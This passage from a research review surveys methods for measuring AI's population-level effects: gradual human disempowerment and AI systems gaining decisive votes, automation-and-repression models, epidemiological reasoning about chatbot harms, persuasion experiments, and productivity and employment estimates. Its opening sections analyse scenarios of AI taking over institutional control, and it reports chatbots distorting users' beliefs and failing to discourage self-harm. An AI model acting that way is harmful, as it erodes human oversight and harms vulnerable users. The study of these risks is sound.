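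Moon and Boudreaux also propose measuring decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. On a board of seven that decides by majority, the smallest such groups have four members. If AI systems go from holding three seats to four, they gain the majority that people had. The smallest decisive coalitions stay the same size, so detecting the change requires looking at who belongs to them. Even that can mislead, because a board of seven people may be voting on options that an AI system chose. Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything, but by that definition the coalition could also be a handful of people.

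Moon and Boudreaux say that existing AI evaluations do not assess such structural effects, and RAND describes work on "agency audits" to fill the gap. Such an audit would have to examine the organisation as well as the model. Studies of chatbot conversations cannot replace it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than the patterns it finds in single conversations. Low readings on all these measures would not prove that disempowerment is permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and no realistic way of ever restoring it.

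### Would people keep ownership and votes?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that income no longer paid as wages would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that governments could tax any money AI systems earned for themselves. A few people would then probably hold most of the power, rather than everybody losing it. The notes give a rough guess that universal disempowerment despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

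This objection narrows the claim, but it offers little reassurance to people who own nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that everyone has one brain, so the ability to work is spread widely, whereas a few people own most capital and fewer still own AI services. A government could redistribute the income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state just as its reasons to serve them weakened. They also cite the English landowners who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

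Majority voting could slow automation. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) presents a model in which, when wealth is more concentrated than labour, majority voting leads to less automation than would maximise output, while one vote per dollar may lead to too much.

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, ask what owners would do in response. In their model, workers can revolt, and a revolt succeeds only if enough of them join. Without taxes or repression, the chance that the regime survives is

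$$\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{s_L}{s_K}$$

where $s_L$ and $s_K$ are the shares of income going to labour and capital, and $\beta$ is the strength of the threat. If $\beta=2$ and labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, the chance of survival falls from 75% to 50%. Individual firms ignore this effect, so they automate more than owners as a group would want.

In the model, a state acting for the owners can share income with workers or repress them. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while redistribution becomes more expensive as automation proceeds. The state therefore eventually represses workers unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very costly. This result holds even if firms can create new tasks for workers.

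Democracy offers only limited protection. Once nearly all income comes from capital, owners keep a share $1-\tau$ of output if voters tax them at rate $\tau$. If they overthrow the government, they pay a share $R$ of output for repression and lose everything with probability $\chi$, when a revolt succeeds anyway. A coup therefore pays when

$$\tau>1-(1-\chi)(1-R)$$

With $\chi=5\%$ and $R=65\%$, owners would tolerate taxes of up to 67%. If AI surveillance reduced $R$ to 20%, they would tolerate only 24%.

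The model assumes that owners can act together and care only about their income. Real governments have responded in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues write that Mexican authorities repressed miners who feared displacement, while US authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

### Could AI assistants warn people in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also expects leaders to have truthful assistants that would warn them. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so few would have to agree, and their repeated dealings with one another would make cooperation easier.

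A warning helps only if somebody can gain by acting on it. Suppose two firms would both rather keep people in charge, but either would lose its customers if it did so alone. Honest assistants would tell both firms that they were heading for a bad outcome, but also that keeping people in charge alone would be worse for them. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can solve this problem, as sellers do when they keep prices high, but Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs sustained high prices less well as the number of sellers grew. In the notes' best case for gradual disempowerment, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and most customers come to prefer assistants that play down long-term risks.

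*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at the same time, so one party's loss doesn't have to be another's gain. For example, two rival governments might each hand over military decisions to AI to keep up with the other, and neither would gain control.

### Could people redesign institutions?

If the change is gradual, people will have time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules that require human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individuals. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading costlier rules, and countries that give up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that do not. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the units of text that models process, and urges governments to act before they lose the incentive to do so.

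Rulers have sometimes put employment before efficiency. Acemoglu and colleagues recount that the Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer for inventing a cheap way to move heavy columns, but refused to use it so that he could keep feeding the poor. That choice would have been more harmful to a ruler whose neighbours used the invention.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that reinforces the decline. People who expect to lose out may organise, others may organise against them, and countries may take different paths, so the trend could branch or reverse. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of steady decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect growing economic power to weaken it through politics and culture. In the imagined country, therefore, workers can win the reform if they organise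 while 70% of revenue still depends on them, but not if they wait until the figure is 30%.

### Does economic need bring political power?

Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence that people have more influence over institutions that need them comes from rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. The Intelligence Curse extends the comparison to states and companies that earn most of their revenue from AI.

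The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than some writers draw from it. *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little say, so these states are better evidence of lost influence than of lost welfare. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

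Being needed economically gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need from them. Enslaved people had no political rights, even though slave owners depended on them. Votes can protect people who lack this leverage, for as long as governments respect elections. Democratic governments, for example, spend a great deal on pensioners, who do little paid work.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the premise that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. Kulveit and colleagues make the weaker claim that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. If even that is too generous, people have less influence to lose, but AI could still reduce what they have.

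In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, workers' power comes from the threat of revolt, which grows as labour's share of income falls, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to weaken that threat. Whether people whom the economy no longer needs could still win concessions therefore depends heavily on how easily a government can suppress them. A capability test can measure how well a model identifies faces in a crowd, but the difficulty of repression also depends on how many officials would have to cooperate.

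## Epidemiological methods for moving from individuals to populations

Researchers cannot observe the same country over the same period both with and without AI to see whether its citizens lose influence. Studies of air pollution and diet face the same problem. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, offers ways to estimate effects on a whole population from incomplete data about its members.

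Exposure is contact with a possible cause of harm, and incidence is the rate at which new cases appear. The attributable burden is the number of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. If $N$ people have the exposure and their incidence is $r_1$, compared with $r_0$ for otherwise similar people without it, then the burden is

$$B=N(r_1-r_0)$$

Suppose 10 million people confide in a chatbot, and 3 in 10,000 of them develop a certain illness within a year, compared with 2 in 10,000 similar people who don't confide in one. The chatbot accounts for only 1,000 of the 3,000 cases among its users.

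### Rare harms in very many conversations

A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of never seeing a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. In 100 million conversations, the same harm occurs 10,000 times.

*Who's in Charge?* applies this reasoning to real use. Its researchers, some of them at Anthropic, had Claude models rate 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 for whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. In a severe case of belief distortion, for example, the model would confirm a delusion about a government plot. The right-hand column applies each rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

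| What the ratings found | Share of conversations | Conversations a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |

The figures are for conversations rather than people, and one troubled user may account for many conversations. Other chatbots have different users and behave differently, so the rates may not apply to them. The data also include no $r_0$, so they do not give an attributable burden. Some of these users would have come to believe in a plot without Claude, perhaps through friends or an online forum.

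The researchers consider their rates for actual harm a probable lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. But rating errors could also make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly marked 3 in 10,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 30,000 of the 76,000 cases would be mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human rating, which is good agreement but does not rule out an error rate that small.

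User satisfaction would have been a poor warning of harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than average.

### More incidents, or more use?

A rising number of reported incidents may mean that a system has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have taken an interest. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose separating these. In symbols, the number of reports is

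$$C=q\,E\,h$$

where $E$ is exposure, $h$ is harm per use and $q$ is the share of harmful events that anyone reports.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is US users who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, which collects mostly news reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They instead estimated the number of relevant conversations from user numbers and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

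| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per use fell to a little over half its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", although more people were harmed than before. When they allowed for rough errors in the estimates, 59% of their simulations showed this pattern, 10% showed harm per use rising along with exposure, and the rest were too close to classify.

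The fall in harm per use comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests of its models, because the researchers multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses in those tests. The population estimate therefore needed single-model evaluations. OpenAI ran the tests on conversations it described as challenging. If ordinary conversations about self-harm are easier to handle, both annual totals are too high, though the direction of the trend could still be right.

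The method works less well for deliberate misuse because attackers do not disclose their attacks, and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Sick individuals and sick populations

The burden formula requires a comparison with people who were not exposed. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) explains the problem that arises when everyone is exposed, using the example of possible harm to health from soft drinking water. Everyone in Scotland drank soft water, so comparing sick Scots with healthy Scots would have revealed other differences between them but no effect of the water. The association appeared only when researchers included parts of the UK with harder water.

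Rose distinguished the causes of individual cases, which explain why one person falls ill and a neighbour doesn't, from the causes of the incidence rate, which explain why one population has more illness than another. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot illustrates the difference with smoking. In a group of British civil servants, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of it. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

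If everyone in a country read the news through the same AI assistant, comparing its citizens might show that lonely people were the most likely to adopt a false belief. This comparison could not show how much the assistant had raised the number of false beliefs, because everyone would have had the same exposure to it.

The distinction also affects prevention. Suppose 1% of a million users are vulnerable and have a 1 in 100 chance of harm, while the rest have a 1 in 2,000 chance. There would be 100 cases among vulnerable users and 495 among everyone else. A safeguard that fully protected only vulnerable users would leave most of the harm in place. Halving the risk for everyone would prevent about 300 cases, though vulnerable users would still face a much higher risk than everyone else. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, a review of Rose's paper 20 years on, Doyle, Furey and Flowers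 (2006) conclude that health services need both approaches.

### When one person's treatment affects another

Randomised trials deal with many of the difficulties above, because assigning treatment at random makes the two groups alike on average. But an ordinary trial assumes that treating one person has no effect on others. Epidemiologists and economists call such effects interference.

Suppose a town with a fixed number of vacancies introduces a scheme to help people look for work. Without the scheme, 40% of job seekers would find a job. The town offers help to a randomly chosen half of job seekers, and 44% of that half find work, compared with 36% of the others. An ordinary trial would show a gain of eight percentage points. But 40% of all job seekers still find work, so the scheme has only changed who gets the jobs.

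The comparison group in this trial is no longer a picture of life without the scheme. To get one, researchers need towns where nobody receives help. Let $Y_1(p)$ be the share of people offered help who find work when a share $p$ of job seekers gets the offer, and let $Y_0(p)$ be the share of the others who do. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary trial}&=Y_1(p)-Y_0(p)\\
\text{effect on people not offered help}&=Y_0(p)-Y_0(0)\\
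\text{effect of offering it to everyone}&=Y_1(1)-Y_0(0)
\end{aligned}$$

In the invented town, the first is 8 points and the second is −4 points. If the number of vacancies stays fixed, the third is zero.

Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used such a design to study help finding work for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose people in each area to match that share. The slides for an earlier presentation, *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), call the job seekers in the 0% areas a "super control group". If people who are not offered help do worse in the other areas than in the 0% areas, people who are offered help have probably taken jobs that the others would have had.

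After eight months, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than people who were not. The gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly from taking jobs that other eligible job seekers would have got, particularly where jobs were scarce. Crepon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. A trial that compared only individuals within each area would have made the programme look considerably better.

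Even this design can miss losses among people outside the study. One question in the slides is whether young graduates form a separate labour market. If they also took jobs from older or less educated workers, comparing eligible job seekers across areas would not reveal those losses.

Researchers could study an AI tool for job applications in the same way, by varying the share of applicants who receive it from town to town. This would measure the loss of advantage that Galdin and Silbert had to infer from data on written proposals. But the design needs areas with largely separate job markets, and programmers on Freelancer.com compete for the same jobs wherever they live. It also needs many areas, no matter how many job seekers live in each. Crepon and colleagues divided 235 areas among five shares, which left about 47 areas for each. Researchers who give a tool to people in one town can also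 hardly stop people in the next from using a free chatbot.

### How far a false claim spreads

Interference can also hide a benefit. A chatbot that talks a user out of believing a false claim also protects the people to whom the user would have repeated it. If some of those people are in the trial's comparison group, the difference between the groups understates the chatbot's benefit.

Epidemiologists have a simple equation for how far an infection spreads, which can also describe a rumour. Let $R$ be the average number of people whom each new believer convinces when nobody else has heard the claim, and let $z$ be the share of the population that eventually believes it. In a population of $N$ people who mix at random, each believer convinces any given person with probability $R/N$. There are $zN$ believers in the end, so the chance that a person escapes all of them is

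$$\left(1-\frac{R}{N}\right)^{zN}\approx e^{-Rz}$$

The people who escape are also the share $1-z$ who never believe the claim, which gives

$$z=1-e^{-Rz}$$

Suppose tests show that people who use a certain model pass on false claims 20% less often, and suppose everyone adopts it. $R$ then falls by 20%.

| $R$ before | Share reached before | Share reached after | Fall in the number reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
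| 1.25 | 37% | close to 0% | almost 100% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 31% | 46% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 7% |

The same 20% individual result can produce a fall of 7% or almost 100%, depending on how contagious the claim was. A very contagious claim reaches most people by several routes, so blocking one in five makes little difference. Near $R=1$, the claim is barely spreading fast enough to persist, so the same reduction almost eliminates it. A researcher therefore needs both the 20% figure and $R$ for the particular claim and community to predict the outcome.

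Chance also affects whether a claim spreads. In this model, a claim started by one person takes off with probability $z$. At $R=1.5$, the claim dies out early 42% of the time and otherwise reaches 58% of the population.

The equation assumes that hearing the claim from one person can be enough to convince someone, and that nobody argues against it. Many beliefs probably spread more like Granovetter's riot, in which people join only after several others have. The AI agents in Baumann and Starnini's experiment also responded to the number and the share of their contacts who had passed on a post. A claim may also spread less far through real social networks than through a population that mixes at random, because friends who all know one another repeat it to some people who have already heard it.

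### From a conversation to an election

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good evidence about individuals. In four experiments with 6,923 people, chatbots and human persuaders tried to change people's minds in written conversations, or to get them to donate to charity. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the three experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the chatbots shifted those ratings more than any group of human persuaders did.

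That does not mean a campaign using a chatbot would win an election. Most of the missing information is the kind an epidemiologist would ask for.

The typical conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot that long without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see digital content generally varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach may matter more.

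The chatbots outperformed human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the policy at first, and by 3.7 points among people who were fairly favourable. If a campaign's chatbot attracts mainly the campaign's own supporters, the campaign will gain less than the average effect suggests. The participants had volunteered for online studies, and other people may react differently.

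In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. For this group, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody knows what the effect was after a week or a month, or whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

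**Counter-messages.** Each participant heard from one side. In an election the opponents have chatbots as well, and so do newspapers and friends who disagree.

A rough calculation shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose campaign A has such a conversation with 5% of voters, and campaign B does the same with 4% on the opposite side. If everyone votes immediately afterwards, A's conversations alone move average opinion by $0.05\times12.9=0.65$ points. If the conversations took place ten months before the vote, the shift is about 0.1 points, or 0.02 after subtracting B's effect. These figures measure agreement with a policy, and the experiment on donations is a reason for caution in using them to predict votes. Chatbots raised far more money than canvassers did on the day, but when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on what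 they gave.

The result also depends on what a campaign's chatbot replaces. If it replaces human canvassers who would have reached the same voters, the gain is the difference between the chatbot's effect and theirs, which is 5.6 points at first and 1.5 points after some months. If it reaches people no canvasser would have contacted, the gain is the chatbot's full effect.

Even the initial effect may not carry over to another setting. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited some chatbots to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's, those chatbots lost their advantage over coached debaters. The unrestricted chatbots seem to have been more persuasive because they made many more factual claims, accurate or not. On a platform with short messages, the same model might therefore persuade no better than a well-prepared person.

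### How far the comparison with disease holds

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying AI as an influence on health, much as researchers study air pollution. It distinguishes personal exposure, which comes from choosing to use an AI tool, from ambient exposure, which comes from a person's surroundings. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have a doctor who relies on AI or an insurance claim decided by an algorithm. One person's use can also become another's ambient exposure, for instance when it changes what a platform shows the user's friends.

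As an example of such research, Parikh and colleagues outline a study of whether regular chatbot use leads to depression in teenagers. It would follow 13- to 17-year-olds without depression for 12 months, record their chatbot use from surveys and app logs, and count new cases of depression. It would have to account for the possibility that teenagers who are becoming depressed turn to chatbots, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they were not.

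Exposure to chatbots is harder to define than exposure to smoke in the air, because an hour of use could be spent with a maths tutor or a simulated girlfriend. Chatbots also adapt to each user, so two teenagers with the same app may have different experiences. Whether the effect is good or bad may also depend on the amount of use, since moderate use could help people whom heavy use would harm.

AI products can change while a study is running. Viruses mutate too, but a company can replace an AI model for all its users at once. Shen and colleagues' teams of agents behaved very differently with Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which were released less than four months apart. A 12-month study would average over several such versions. *Who's in Charge?* found that the potential for harm rose in more than 500,000 user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around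 June 2025. Anthropic had recently released two new models, but the mix of topics had also changed, and perhaps the kind of people who left ratings had too. The study could not separate these causes.

Measurement is another weak point. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) says that researchers could not reliably link cholesterol to heart disease until a US programme had given more than 500 laboratories a common standard for measuring it. The paper proposes a standard record for professionals' interactions with AI, in which a language model scores how well each answer fits the evidence and the relevant rules. It acknowledges that, unlike a cholesterol test, this instrument is the same kind of system as the thing it measures. The objection also applies to *Who's in Charge?*, where Claude rated conversations with Claude and may share some of the blind spots it was looking for.

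The most serious difficulty is that people without exposure are becoming rare. In a US survey that Parikh and colleagues use, 57% of adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Use also varied with education. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Education is strongly related to health, so a researcher who simply compared users with non-users could easily attribute the benefits of schooling to AI. With ambient exposure, there may soon be no unexposed people left for comparison, as with soft water in Scotland.

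Researchers can still compare people or places with more and less exposure. Parikh and colleagues suggest using differences between countries' rules, and moments when a government passes a law or a platform changes its safety filters. In one respect AI is easier to study than a disease, because a developer can release a new version in randomly chosen regions first. This would show what difference the new version makes, but not what either version does compared with no AI. Parikh and colleagues point out that companies hold most of the data such studies need, and want governments to require companies to share it.

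## Macroeconomic methods for moving from tasks to output and employment

Economists also have few unexposed people to use as a comparison group once nearly everybody works with AI. They can still estimate how much AI raises total output by adding up what it saves in each task, because total output is close to a sum. Employment is harder to estimate because it also depends on what firms do with the savings and where workers go next.

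### Adding up cost savings

Suppose an economy spends 2% of its total costs on translation, and AI halves the cost of translating. The economy can then produce what it did before for 1% less. If the freed people and machines find equally productive work elsewhere, it produces about 1% more. The economist Charles Hulten proved a general version of this in 1978. Let $s_i$ be task $i$'s share of all costs and $c_i$ the proportion of that cost which AI saves. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs together, is then

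$$\Delta\text{TFP}\approx\sum_i s_i\,c_i$$

Cheaper translation also leads firms to translate documents they previously left untranslated. The formula omits this, but the omission hardly matters when the saving is small. In a competitive economy, translating these extra documents was already worth almost as much as it cost, so translating them now adds little.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. The paper first circulated in 2024, and its inputs reflect what economists knew then. About 19.9% of the economy's tasks were exposed to AI, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Early experiments suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs, and labour made up 57% of the cost of exposed tasks. The gain over ten years is the product:

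$$0.199\times0.23\times0.27\times0.57\approx0.7\%$$

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, puts his result at about 0.06% a year, which is close to this. The table shows how the ten-year gain changes with the inputs, with labour's share held at 57%.

| | Tasks exposed | Part of those that firms automate | Saving in labour cost | Gain in TFP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
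| Twice the saving | 19.9% | 23% | 54% | 1.4% |
| Half of all tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.8% |
| Firms automate every exposed task | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| All three changes | 50% | 100% | 54% | 15% |

Tests of a model and its users can measure the saving and help estimate exposure. How many of the exposed tasks firms automate depends on their costs and on how quickly they reorganise. Changing that input alone changes the result here by a factor of more than four.

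*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same formula with newer experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which task time fell by 8% with each year of progress in the leading models. The paper projects a productivity gain of 175.1% in exposed tasks over ten years and multiplies it by the same 19.9% and 57%, which gives about 20%. This is 28 times the result from Acemoglu's inputs. A factor of about 4.3 comes from dropping the 23%, and so assuming that AI reaches every exposed task, and a factor of about 6.5 comes from the larger effect on each task.

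The 20% also depends on a choice that is easy to miss. The formula calls for a cost saving, and a saving can never exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175.1% more productive needs 36% of the time for the same work, which is a saving of 64%. Putting 64% into the formula gives 7%. For small changes it makes no difference which measure economists use, but for changes this large the answer depends on how readily the economy shifts towards the tasks that have become cheap:

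- about 8% if it needs all tasks in fixed proportions;
- about 12% if it always spends the same share of its money on each task;
- about 20% if each 1% fall in a task's relative price leads firms to use 2% more of it relative to other tasks.

Even someone who knew exactly how much time AI will save in every task would be unsure of the total by a factor of more than two.

### New tasks and automated research

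Hulten's theorem weights tasks by their shares before the change. A task that nobody performs yet has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however valuable it later becomes. In 1985, the formula would have given no weight to designing websites. Acemoglu says the method works so long as AI acts through cost savings and productivity improvements at the task level. Recognizing this limit does not give us a better number to use, because nobody can measure the share of a task that does not exist.

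A different objection is that automating research can change how fast productivity grows every year. Suppose productivity would normally grow by 1% a year and automated research raised that to 1.5%. After ten years, productivity would be about 5% higher than otherwise, seven times the gain from Acemoglu's inputs, and the difference would keep widening. The dispute is over whether such an acceleration is likely. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes the economist Jones's argument that research has bottlenecks too. Any steps that are hard to speed up, such as running a clinical trial, limit what faster work on the others can achieve. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The two positions differ mainly in how many steps stay slow and for how long.

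### Where the gain in software goes

Software development shows how bottlenecks work in practice, because developers leave a record of each stage. A developer writes lines of code and saves related changes together as a commit. The developer then opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. The team periodically packages the project as a release for users.

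In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same week would have been worse because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted each of three successive kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

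| Stage | Activity as a multiple of its level without the tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The increase shrinks sharply from lines to files, and again after pull requests. The first drop may not be much of a loss, since an AI tool can write ten lines where a person would write three. The second is more informative, because agents can produce a pull request unaided, but in these data people still did the later stages.

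Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort, mostly human. If the earlier stage produces $A$ times as much and later effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by the factor

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is how heavily the stage depends on what it receives, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more input from the earlier stage can replace effort at this one. Their estimate of $\sigma$ is 0.25, so $\rho=-3$ and extra input is a poor substitute for effort. If, for illustration, $\theta=0.5$, the next stage produces 24% more when the earlier stage produces 2.8 times as much, and only 26% more when the earlier stage produces an unlimited amount. Past a certain point, a better coding model would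 therefore add almost nothing until something sped up the later work. The calculation is a little too pessimistic because it holds developers' effort fixed, when they can spend some of the time they save on writing code on reviewing.

Counting releases also doesn't measure how much each one improves the software, so users may have gained more than 30%. Demirer and colleagues looked for such gains in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data don't show whether these apps are poor or people take time to discover them, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

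AI's effect on the developers who adopt it does not determine its effect on all developers. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses the work of 160,000 developers to estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions (small blocks of code) in the US, and that this raises quarterly output, measured by code contributions, by 3.6%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

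Here most of the extra code did get through review, because the company changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share on which somebody wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%.

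It is unclear whether the company lost anything by this. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But that measure would miss security faults and code that will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues have no data on what the added code was worth to customers. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited access to the tools and many new projects. The gain from adoption was 44% in its newer code, but about 12% in its older code and too uncertain there to distinguish from zero.

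A test of how fast a model writes code would have been accurate in both studies. Most of the gain among the GitHub developers never reached a release, while more of it did at the company because people checked less.

### The missing intercept

The doubling at the company is larger than the effect He and colleagues attribute to AI. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. They used difference-in-differences, the method behind the Stack Overflow estimate, to compare developers with their coworkers in the same month. This cancels out anything that changed for everybody, such as a holiday or a company-wide shift to splitting work into more pull requests.

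The comparison should remove shared changes that have nothing to do with AI, such as holidays, but it also removes shared changes that AI causes. For example, a developer who never uses the tools may write less code because colleagues who do use them send more code to review.

In an economy, general-equilibrium effects can reach everybody in this way. These are the changes that arise because prices, wages and other people's choices adjust to a first change. A worker who loses a job spends less in shops that have nothing to do with AI, and a firm whose costs fall may cut its prices, which leaves its customers with more to spend elsewhere. Let $x_j$ be 1 for an occupation exposed to AI and 0 for another. The change in employment is

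$$\Delta_j=a+b\,x_j$$

Comparing the two occupations gives $b$. Any effect AI has on both is part of the intercept $a$, where it is mixed with the effects of interest rates, population growth and everything else that affects both. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

Suppose each of two occupations has 100 workers, and would still have 100 if AI did not exist.

| What AI does | Exposed occupation | Other occupation | Gap | Total |
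| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten exposed workers lose their jobs and spend less, which costs five more jobs in each occupation | 85 | 95 | 10 | 180 |
| Ten exposed workers lose their jobs and nothing else changes | 90 | 100 | 10 | 190 |
| Five exposed workers move to the other occupation | 95 | 105 | 10 | 200 |
| Ten exposed workers lose their jobs, but lower prices create ten jobs in each occupation | 100 | 110 | 10 | 210 |

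The gap is ten in every row, while AI's effect on total employment ranges from a loss of 20 jobs to a gain of ten. Statisticians can count the total but can't tell how much of its change AI caused. If they observed 85 and 95, the second row combined with a mild recession would fit those figures just as well as the first row alone. Moves by workers are especially misleading, because each one widens the gap by two without changing the total.

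Collecting the same data on more workers does not reveal population-level effects. Two-stage trials measure these effects by leaving some areas untreated, but no part of a national economy is now without AI.

### Conflicting evidence on employment

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a common design for studying AI's effect on jobs. Researchers score each occupation's exposure to AI, then check whether employment has changed differently in high-scoring occupations. The scores usually come from judgements about which tasks a language model could help with, so these studies test how well a model's capability predicts a collective outcome.

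In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

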